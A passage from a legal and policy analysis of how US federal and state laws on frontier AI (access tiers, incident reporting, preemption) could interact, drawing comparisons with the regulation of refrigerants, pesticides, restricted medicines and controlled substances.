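Cybersecurity tiers may fall largely outside these duties. All three laws treat help with biological or chemical weapons as a catastrophic risk even when a person directs the work, but they include a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack that a criminal launches personally, using an exploit from a model, doesn't count no matter how much damage it does.

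The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Unauthorized access counts only if it involves the model's weights and results in death or injury. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April used the hosted model to build simple websites, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the access under any of the three laws.

New York and Illinois come closest to controlling release. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Neither law expressly allows the regulator to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is a registration rather than a license. The fine for failing to register is $1,000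 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### Where state and federal rules could collide

A state could turn a registration requirement into a licensing requirement and ban a model that federal rules allow. Such a ban would currently conflict with little federal law, because the federal review process is voluntary and gives developers no right to release anything. If Congress created binding tiers, a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to guarantee access to qualified users or only to permit it.

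Differing identity checks are burdensome but seldom conflict, and none of the four laws prescribes one. If a federal rule required a photo ID and a state also required a professional certificate, the developer could ask for both, and most of the burden would fall on applicants. Suppose three states each add a check that wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate applicants, the figure from the earlier invented example. If the errors are independent, a legitimate organization that works in all three states has about a 14% chance of failing at least one check. If the checks all wrongly reject the same applicants, fewer legitimate applicants fail, but the extra checks also stop few additional attackers.

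State limits on the data used for verification are more likely to contradict a federal rule directly. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it scans the geometry of someone's face. The company must destroy the scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A live selfie could fall under this law if software measures the face. Developers could meet the consent requirement by asking users. But if a federal rule required developers to keep scans for five years so that investigators could trace stolen accounts, no developer could obey both laws, and the federal rule would prevail. Federal drafters could avoid the conflict by requiring developers to keep a record that the check succeeded instead of the scan.

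Incident deadlines are less of a problem than they appear, because a developer can meet every ordinary deadline by reporting to all three states within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three states also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states have also arranged to accept federal reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. California's regulator may accept them without receiving a copy of each report, while New York's still wants copies. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore satisfy California and New York but leave developers reporting separately to Illinois.

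Federal secrecy requirements are harder to reconcile with the state laws. All three laws define deployment to exclude access given mainly for evaluation, so the 30-day government preview would not normally trigger a public report. Trusted partners who use a model to repair their own software are not mainly evaluating it, so the developer would probably have to publish its transparency report by the time the first partner got access. The developer could redact details to protect national security, but a federal order to keep the entire partner stage secret would conflict with the duty to publish a report at all.

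California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a military contract forbids a company to withdraw a model and the company's framework would require withdrawal, the contract takes precedence. This protects the government's access to the model, but it also lets a federal agency remove a state safeguard through a contract that the public may never see.

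### Trying to displace state law without a statute

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws by executive action. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for a federal broadband program's funds for purposes other than building networks. The order called for a national framework that would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and their own purchases of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*.

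None of this displaces a state law, because that power belongs mainly to Congress and an executive order needs its own valid legal basis. The order's opening, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but only on a legal ground that existed before the order. The funding condition pressures states, since a state can keep its law and lose the money. Congress controls federal spending, so a state could also challenge the condition if the broadband statute does not authorize it.

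The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, 90 days to explain when state laws requiring changes to "truthful outputs" are preempted. The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months after that deadline. Its argument has three steps:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices.
2. A company deceives its customers if it secretly steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect.
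3. A state law that forces a company to do this conflicts with Section 5, so federal law displaces it.

The third step has some basis, because if Section 5 did forbid something that a state required, an act of Congress would displace the state law, not the agency's opinion. But such a conflict is hard to show. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposed statement as guidance, not a rule, so it cannot bind a state by itself. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must also interpret statutes themselves without deferring to an agency's reading. A company might avoid deception simply by disclosing how the state's requirement affects its answers.

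The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the proposal exceeds the agency's powers under Section 5 and cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. EFF also argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the FTC would judge which AI answers are accurate enough.

The proposal poses little threat to access tiers. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. Openly refusing a request for an exploit also deceives nobody. A developer would have a weaker defense if it secretly gave unvetted users a deliberately faulty exploit, because they would reasonably expect a working answer or a refusal. Developers should therefore tell users when a tier withholds something, as Wybitul's design does by naming the missing credential.

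### What the Commerce Clause adds

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, which would be the natural basis for a federal statute on access tiers. Courts also read this power as limiting the states, even when Congress has passed no law. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state law may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than its local benefits justify.

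The federal task force could use this argument against the frontier laws because they affect developers well beyond the states that passed them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

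A state law is not invalid merely because it affects other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. California had applied the same rule to its own farmers. The state frontier AI laws also treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so a claim that they discriminate looks weak. The claim that they burden trade too heavily is harder to dismiss in advance, but publishing documents costs a large developer much less than redesigning its product would.

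A state access tier could be more vulnerable to a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. An Ohio law that let only Ohio-based security firms use models to write exploits would favor local companies over their competitors and would probably fail. A law that required every firm serving Ohio customers to pass the same background check would have a better chance, unless compliance forced developers to change access nationwide. Congress can also permit state rules that the clause would otherwise forbid.

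### Colorado and Utah

No court seems to have ruled on the administration's main theories yet. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's argument would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was aimed mainly at discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and on May 14, 2026, before a court could rule, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC's July proposal also targets the revised act.

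Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, required child-protection plans for popular chatbots, and let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and nobody can prove that it decided the outcome. Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so he could try again in 2027.

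Both cases show that a state can abandon a rule that no court has found invalid. They offer little evidence about access tiers, since Colorado's act concerned discrimination and HB 286 concerned transparency and child safety.

### One national rule or many state rules

The most common argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with many different laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The differences between the frontier laws are modest, however. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and Illinois copied much of the same text, so a developer can use one framework and one transparency report for most purposes. The burden may still spread to more companies. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200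 by 2030.

If access rules differed by state, a developer would have to sort its users by state, train reviewers in each set of rules, and decide what happens when a vetted tester travels. This would cost much more than publishing another document on a website, so the cost argument for preemption is stronger for access tiers than for the laws states have passed so far.

Spillovers between states are an even better reason for national tiers. Suppose Illinois forbids developers to provide exploits to anyone in the state, while Indiana allows it. An attacker in Indiana can still get an exploit and use it against a Chicago hospital, but the hospital's own testers can't get the same help. The Illinois rule therefore gives the state little protection. Indiana's policy also puts people in Illinois at risk, though they had no vote on it.

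Federal expertise is also a reason for federal control, but a weaker one. Federal agencies have a classified test for cyber abilities that state officials can't use, and it would be wasteful for 50 states to build their own. But a state could base its rule on a federal rating without running the test, so better federal evidence does not by itself require federal control.

Supporters of state laws argue that legislatures can learn from each other. Illinois will require audits from 2028, while California will leave them to developers, so lawmakers can compare the costs and see whether the Illinois audits find serious problems. This argument works well for audits but much less well for access tiers, because an attacker vetted under one state's rules could harm people in another, and crime figures from the two states then wouldn't show which vetting rule was better.

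States can also act when Congress does not. On June 16, 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed Great American AI Act and its three-year freeze on state laws. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Three years is a long time to freeze access rules, because freely available models have been catching up with the best closed ones within months. A freeze without federal tiers would leave developers to set their own tiers, and states would be unable to respond if those choices went badly.

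The Commerce Department's unexplained choice of users for Mythos 5 in June is another reason to keep state law. States can make developers disclose the general conditions they apply, and state attorneys general can enforce published frameworks when federal officials prefer not to. State law could not have corrected the June decision itself, because a state can't order a developer to ignore a valid federal restriction. A second enforcer also brings some risk of political prosecutions, which the three laws reduce by capping fines and protecting statements made reasonably and in good faith.

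On balance, a single national rule on who gets access to a capability is better than separate state rules, provided that it is binding, public and open to appeal. The case for preempting state disclosure, audit and reporting duties is much weaker, because those duties don't split users into different groups and can reveal whether the national tiers work. The present federal review is a poor substitute for either such a national rule or the state duties.

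Timing may also shape the outcome. In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and took full control of six more state governments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster than Congress. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, just before the new Congress meets. By the time Congress passes a statute, developers will probably have built their reporting systems around a 72-hour deadline, and a federal rule with the same deadline would save them from building new ones.

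## How laws on refrigerants, pesticides and medicines combine federal tiers with state rules

When Congress restricts a useful but dangerous product, it has to decide how far states may add their own rules. Federal laws on refrigerants, pesticides and medicines all restrict some users or uses more tightly than others, but they leave the states very different amounts of power. Courts have interpreted several of these laws, so people drafting access tiers can see how courts have applied the wording in practice.

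### A shrinking supply of refrigerants

Most refrigerators and air conditioners in recent decades have run on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that also propel the medicine in inhalers and put out fires on aircraft. When they leak, most HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut US production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons in steps. The U.S. Code text, *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020), sets each step as a percentage of a baseline, which is the yearly average for 2011 to 2013 plus a share of the 1989 figures for two older families of gases.

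| Years | Cap, as a share of the baseline | Cut from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% | |
| 2024–2028 | 60% | One third |
| 2029–2033 | 30% | One half |
| 2034–2035 | 20% | One third |
| 2036 onward | 15% | One quarter |

A company needs allowances to produce or import HFCs. The number it needs for a given amount of gas depends on the gas's exchange value, which reflects how strongly it warms the climate. The value is 1,430 for HFC-134a and 675 for HFC-32, so the same allowances cover about 2.1 times as much HFC-32. Companies can therefore sell more if they switch to a less harmful gas. They can also trade allowances, but an allowance for 2026 covers only that year's production and imports (EPA, 2025). Under the act, an allowance is not a property right, and the government can limit or end it.

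Congress protected six uses of hydrofluorocarbons as the supply shrinks: inhalers, defense sprays, a structural foam for boats and trailers, semiconductor manufacturing, mission-critical military equipment, and fire suppression on aircraft. For the first five years, the EPA had to provide all the allowances these uses needed. According to the EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2025), the agency sets aside allowances for these uses first and divides the rest among other companies.

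As the cap falls, that priority leaves a smaller share of the supply for everyone else. If the protected uses always needed 5% of the baseline, an invented figure, they would take one twelfth of the supply under the 60% cap, one sixth under the 30% cap and one third under the final cap.

At least every five years, the EPA must check whether each protected use still lacks a safe, workable substitute and whether the ordinary market still can't supply enough HFCs for it. EPA's *Final Rule* (2025) renewed five of the uses for 2026 to 2030 and dropped defense sprays. Anyone can petition to add a new use. The EPA must publish the complete petition with a proposed answer within 180 days and take final action within 270.

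### Limits by sector

The cap limits the total supply of HFCs but not who uses them or for what. A separate part of the act lets the EPA restrict HFCs in a particular sector, such as supermarket refrigeration. These restrictions can take effect no sooner than a year after the EPA issues them. They don't apply to the protected uses, or to equipment that existed before the act unless its owner converts it to a different refrigerant.

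EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023) set the first limits under this power. The agency reopened them in 2025, partly because of concerns about how long companies had to comply, according to its fact sheet (*American Innovation and Manufacturing Act* (2025)). The revised rule, EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), followed in May. Supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses get looser limits until 2032, and makers of refrigerated laboratory centrifuges have until 2028 to comply, according to J. J. Keller's *Final rule revises HFC use restrictions and compliance timelines for specific subsectors*. An environmental group has challenged the revision in a federal appeals court (NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026)).

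The national cap did not change, because Congress wrote the percentages into the act. The act lets the EPA speed up the schedule if someone petitions for it, but not slow it down. *EPA to Rollback Basis for Climate Change Rules*, from the distributors' trade association HARDI, says the industry asked for this narrow law because companies wanted certainty before investing in equipment.

### Which state refrigerant rules give way

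The act displaces surprisingly little state law. For five years from December 27, 2020, no state or locality could enforce a rule "restricting the management or use of a regulated substance" within one of the six protected uses. If the EPA renews a use, this preemption continues, but for no more than five years after the first period ends. The wording has several consequences:

- States can still restrict HFCs in supermarkets, homes and offices, because the clause doesn't mention those uses. A stricter state limit for supermarkets could therefore stay in force when the EPA relaxed the federal one.
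- Preemption for the five renewed uses ends in late December 2030, even if the EPA renews their allowances again.
- A use that the EPA adds in response to a petition gets allowances but no protection from state law, because the clause covers only the uses that Congress listed.

Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* describes the act as preempting new state regulations, but the clause also stops states from enforcing existing ones. The clause suspends enforcement without repealing the rules, so a state would not have to pass its rule again when the period ended. It is less clear whether the clause covers state bans on sales, since it mentions only "management or use". A court might decide that banning the sale of HFC inhalers restricts their use, but a state could argue that it doesn't.

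One exemption can combine several privileges, as it did for makers of defense sprays. They lost their reserved allowances for 2026. They also lost their protection from state rules, under the act's wording, when the first five years ended. They can still buy HFCs on the open market, and the EPA exempted them from its own sector limits.

The preemption clause displaces state rules for the uses that Congress guaranteed allowances, because a guaranteed supply of propellant is of no use to an inhaler company in a state that bans the propellant. Congress guaranteed supermarkets no such supply and left state rules on their refrigerants in place.

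### Pesticides: national labels, stricter local use

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) sorts pesticides by who may apply them. With limited exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide until the EPA has registered it. The public can use many registered products, but only certified applicators, or people working under their direct supervision, may use the restricted ones. States run most of the certification under plans that the EPA approves. A state can also register an extra use of a product to meet a special local need, and the EPA can exempt a state or federal agency from the act in an emergency, such as the arrival of a new pest.

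States may regulate the sale or use of a registered pesticide more strictly than the EPA does, but they may not permit anything that federal law prohibits (The Regulatory Review, *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*, 2026). A state could ban a product that the EPA allows, or require more training for the people who spray it. However, it may not impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

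FIFRA lets a "State" set stricter rules but doesn't mention towns. In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), a landowner wanted to spray his land from the air, but the town of Casey allowed him to spray only from the ground and only on part of the land. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that FIFRA left towns no power to regulate pesticides, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that the law's failure to mention towns was not enough to displace their rules, and that each state could decide how much of its power to share with them. Many states have since passed laws forbidding local pesticide rules, so a town's power now depends mainly on its state legislature.

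### When an approval becomes a requirement

The label clause led to a much larger dispute. John Durnell, of St. Louis, developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using the weedkiller Roundup for years, and won $1.25 million in a Missouri court, according to News From The States. He claimed that the label should have warned him about cancer. Monsanto, which makes Roundup, denies that the weedkiller causes cancer, and the EPA had repeatedly approved the label without a cancer warning.

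Courts treat the legal duty behind a jury verdict as a requirement, much like a state labelling rule, because a company that has to pay damages for leaving out a warning is under pressure to add one. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court let states enforce labelling duties that matched FIFRA's own. FIFRA forbids labels that lack adequate warnings, so Durnell could argue that Missouri law only repeated the federal duty. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026) describes how lower courts disagreed about such claims after *Bates*.

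On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 against Durnell in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* quotes the central holding that, by registering Roundup without a cancer warning, the EPA had created a federal labelling requirement "that cannot be altered by state law, including state tort suits". A verdict that demanded a warning therefore differed from the federal requirement. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that Missouri's duty was parallel to FIFRA's.

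The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sent Durnell's case back to Missouri, and later told another Missouri court to reconsider a second Roundup judgment. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) explains that the holding applies only where the EPA had decided that the product didn't need the warning. *Bates* also left room for lawsuits over defective design or manufacture. People who think a label is wrong can still petition the EPA to change or cancel the registration, though a petition can't compensate someone who is already ill. The majority mentioned petitions in a passage quoted in Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026).

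The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products whose statutes have similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. It could also apply to AI if a statute on access barred state requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. If a federal agency had approved a developer's filters under such a statute, a hospital that suffered an attack because a filter was weak might be unable to sue under state law, since a verdict for the hospital would in effect require a different filter.

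### Medicines with restricted distribution

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attaches extra controls to a few dangerous medicines through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Some of these plans only require the manufacturer to give doctors and patients safety information. For a drug that would otherwise be too harmful to allow, the FDA can also require trained prescribers, restrict the drug to certain clinics, or have doctors monitor each patient. These safe-use requirements are the closest match to an access tier in the older laws. They must be proportionate to the risk and not unduly burden patients' access. The FDA can waive them in some public health emergencies.

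The Fourth Circuit's *GenBioPro, Inc. v. Raynes* (2025) concerns mifepristone, the first of two drugs in a medication abortion, which has been under an FDA safety program called a REMS since 2011. At first only certified physicians could prescribe it, and patients had to take it in the provider's clinic. The FDA widened access in stages. By 2023 it still required prescribers to be certified, but they no longer had to be physicians, and patients could get the drug by mail.

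After the Supreme Court returned abortion to the states in 2022, West Virginia banned it in most circumstances. GenBioPro, which makes generic mifepristone, argued that federal law displaced the ban as it applied to the drug. It relied on field preemption, because the FDA's controls were so detailed, and on conflict preemption, because the ban upset the balance Congress had struck between safety and access.

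The court rejected both arguments by two votes to one. In areas that states have long regulated, such as health and safety, courts presume that Congress left state law alone unless it clearly said otherwise. Judge Wilkinson found no such statement. Congress had written an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but none for prescription drugs, and a 1962 provision preserved state drug laws unless there was a "direct and positive conflict". He concluded that the federal rules set a minimum and that states could add stricter ones.

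He also held that the instruction not to unduly burden access limits only what the FDA may impose and gives patients no right to the drug. Otherwise, he argued, states could not restrict fentanyl, which also has a REMS. On his reading, states decide whether abortion is legal, and the FDA decides how doctors may prescribe mifepristone where it is.

Judge Benjamin's dissent argues for treating a restricted tier as a balance that the federal government has already settled. She pointed out that West Virginia could imprison people for providing a drug that the federal government had certified them to provide. She also noted that only 77 such plans were active, covering less than 1% of approved drugs. Displacing state bans on those drugs would therefore leave most state drug regulation intact. That point answers the worry about breadth better than it answers the fentanyl example, since fentanyl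 is one of the drugs that would be affected.

The trial judge held that federal law displaced West Virginia's ban on prescribing mifepristone by telemedicine, and that ruling was not part of the appeal. So the state could forbid almost every abortion but couldn't, according to that judge, forbid remote prescribing in the cases that remained legal. This is consistent with Wilkinson's division between whether and how, even though the narrower rule was the one displaced.

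The law is still unsettled. Greer Donley, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Drug Ruling Unlikely to End Debate on State Oversight* (2025), said the decision "theoretically provides support for banning other FDA-approved drugs". The Fourth Circuit, which issued that decision, scheduled argument for October 2026 on North Carolina's restrictions on how patients get mifepristone (Mealey's *4th Circuit To Hear Argument In North Carolina Mifepristone Preemption Appeal* (2026)).

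Louisiana instead challenged the federal tier itself in court. In May 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel sided with the state and cut off mail access to mifepristone nationwide, but the Supreme Court paused the ruling three days later (Healthcare Dive, 2026). The full Fifth Circuit then scheduled a new hearing for September, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sets Argument Date In Case Debating In-Person Visits For Mifepristone* (2026). By winning such a case, a state can change access for patients nationwide, which it could not do by passing a stricter law of its own.

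### Controlled substances

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules and requires manufacturers, pharmacies and prescribers to register. Congress disclaimed any intent to occupy the field, so the act displaces a state law only when there is a "positive conflict" and the two laws "cannot consistently stand together". States can therefore restrict opioids more tightly than federal law does. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not use the act to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-dying law. Some states have also licensed cannabis shops while federal law prohibited the same sales, which is possible partly because federal agents can't visit every shop. Such a gap would be harder to sustain for hosted AI models, because a few large developers supply them and would not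 risk breaking federal law to serve customers whom a state had licensed.

### The four regimes compared

| | HFC refrigerants | Pesticides | High-risk medicines | Controlled substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tiers | A falling cap, with limits by sector | General or certified users | Ordinary approval, safety information or certified distribution | Five schedules and registration |
| Special treatment | Reserved allowances for listed uses | Special local needs and emergencies | Waivers in some health emergencies | Research and medical use, with registration |
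| State rules displaced | Limits on the protected uses, for ten years at most | Labelling that differs from the federal label | No express clause for prescription drugs | Only those in positive conflict |
| State rules that survive | Limits on other uses | Stricter rules on sale and use | A near-total abortion ban, in the Fourth Circuit | Most stricter rules |
| Main dispute | Relaxed federal limits on some sectors | Whether approving a label bars lawsuits | Whether a federal tier guarantees access | How far states may depart from federal policy |

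### Where the analogy fails

Officials can count and stop physical goods such as HFCs, which arrive at ports in containers. The EPA's 2025 rule clarifies that the government may auction illegal imports it has seized. But officials also need legal authority to count goods, and a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's provisions on transporting and tracking HFCs, according to Harvard's tracker. A statute on model access should therefore specify which records developers must keep and who may inspect them.

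Allowances also suit HFCs because a tonne of a given gas does the same damage whoever releases it, so companies can trade permission to produce or import it without adding to climate damage. But the harm from an exploit depends on who has it, so a hospital's tester must not be able to sell permission to request exploits.

Local pesticide rules work because much of the harm happens near where the pesticide is used. Casey could protect its residents from drifting spray by stopping aerial spraying there. A state can't stop exploits at its border in the same way, which is the strongest reason not to copy FIFRA's permission for stricter state rules on sale. FIFRA's permission for stricter rules on use suits AI models better, for example when a city sets rules for how its own police use them.

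FIFRA's label clause is an awkward precedent for AI because it makes companies' disclosures uniform, whereas the better arrangement for AI seems to be national access tiers with state disclosure duties. Pesticide labels are attached to every container, so different state warnings would require different packaging, but a developer can send New York an incident report without changing what users in Ohio see. The argument for uniform labels does apply to notices inside the model, such as a message telling a user which credential is missing, but it gives much less support to preempting state audits.

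A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a refrigerant, pesticide or medicine. When the EPA cancels a pesticide, farmers may still have some in their barns, and a supermarket's refrigeration can run on the same HFCs for years. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. A gradual schedule for withdrawing a hosted model would therefore mainly protect businesses that depend on it, such as Legion LegalTech. The one-year wait before an HFC sector limit takes effect could be a starting point for routine changes to a tier, though AI changes a lot in a year. Emergency suspensions would need to take effect without a waiting period.

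Companies can recover HFCs from old equipment, then clean or destroy them, but nobody can collect every copy of a model's published weights. Even temporary preemption could therefore have a permanent effect. If federal law barred states for five years from restricting the release of weights, copies would already have spread by the time states could act again. States that lost control over HFC inhalers for five years could still restrict the inhalers sold afterwards.

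### Lessons that survive

Some of the drafting lessons also apply to products that aren't physical. Congress preempted state HFC limits only for uses it had promised to supply. A statute on AI access could likewise stop states from denying access to defenders whom a federal tier admits, without preempting every state rule on the same models. It could also copy the separate time limit on HFC preemption, so that renewing a defender's access would not automatically renew the preemption. A clause letting states restrict the release of weights in the meantime would avoid the permanent effect described above.

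*GenBioPro* suggests that Congress should expressly guarantee access if it wants admitted users to have it in every state. The previous section left open whether binding federal tiers would do this, and the Fourth Circuit's reasoning favors the view that they would only permit access. The precedent is an imperfect match because Wilkinson relied on the long history of state abortion laws and treated the effect on a federally regulated drug as incidental, whereas a state law on who may get exploits from a model would regulate the federal tier's own subject. A court might therefore apply a weaker presumption against preemption, or none. But an express guarantee would settle the question without years of litigation.

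The government's list for Mythos 5 had no published way to apply. A procedure like the one for HFC petitions would provide one, along with a fixed deadline and criteria set by Congress. The 270-day deadline for HFC petitions would be far too long for access to a model, since a free equivalent might arrive first. Two or three weeks would be closer to Anthropic's existing targets for its own applicants.

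## Writing the clause that displaces state rules

Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed four ways to displace state AI laws, and none includes federal access tiers. A state rule on who may use a model would therefore either survive or be displaced with no federal rule to replace it, depending on how the preemption clause describes the subject it covers.

### From a moratorium to a floor

The first proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House put into a 2025 budget bill without any federal safety rules to replace them. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

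Supporters of preemption usually point to its economic benefits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that displacing state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

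In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on using or deploying them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace California's law on disclosing training data and to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

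The draft had critics in both parties and outside Congress. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

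The sponsors then moved the package's safety rules into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would stop states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would turn this clause into floor preemption, so that stronger state laws would survive. She has not released the full text.

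| | Moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | AI laws in general | Laws specifically on developing models | New duties on developers in three areas | Laws weaker than the federal one |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date | Not yet known |
| Federal safety duties | None | Safety frameworks, reports and audits | The same, plus emergency orders | More incident reporting, and new duties for AI that helps build AI |
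| Access tiers | None | None, but some software maintainers get access | None, but emergency orders can restrict particular users | None reported |

Section 9(b) does not expire. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act" at a panel on December 1. The three-year limit is in the June draft but not in the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

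### Prospects in the new Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again.

Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This improves the prospects for Trahan's version, but it would still need Republican votes. Democrats will be four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him, and would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. A veto is plausible because in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national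 standard", and a floor would let states add their own requirements.

The original bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan may lose that bipartisan sponsorship. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. None of the three speakers at the December 1 panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

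### What happens without federal tiers

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish any general restrictions on using a model, but it doesn't prescribe any. Section 8 comes closest to creating tiered access. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict it for particular people, purposes or channels of access. For example, an order could let vetted hospitals keep using a model and cut off everyone else.

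Section 8 would fix several problems with the June directive against Anthropic. The Secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order.

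Customers would have no such right, however, and the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order. Courts could not review it until a final order followed, except on a constitutional claim, so a provisional order that lapsed might never come before a judge. These powers are for emergencies and can't replace permanent tiers.

The June draft would also have required large developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for cybersecurity, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement.

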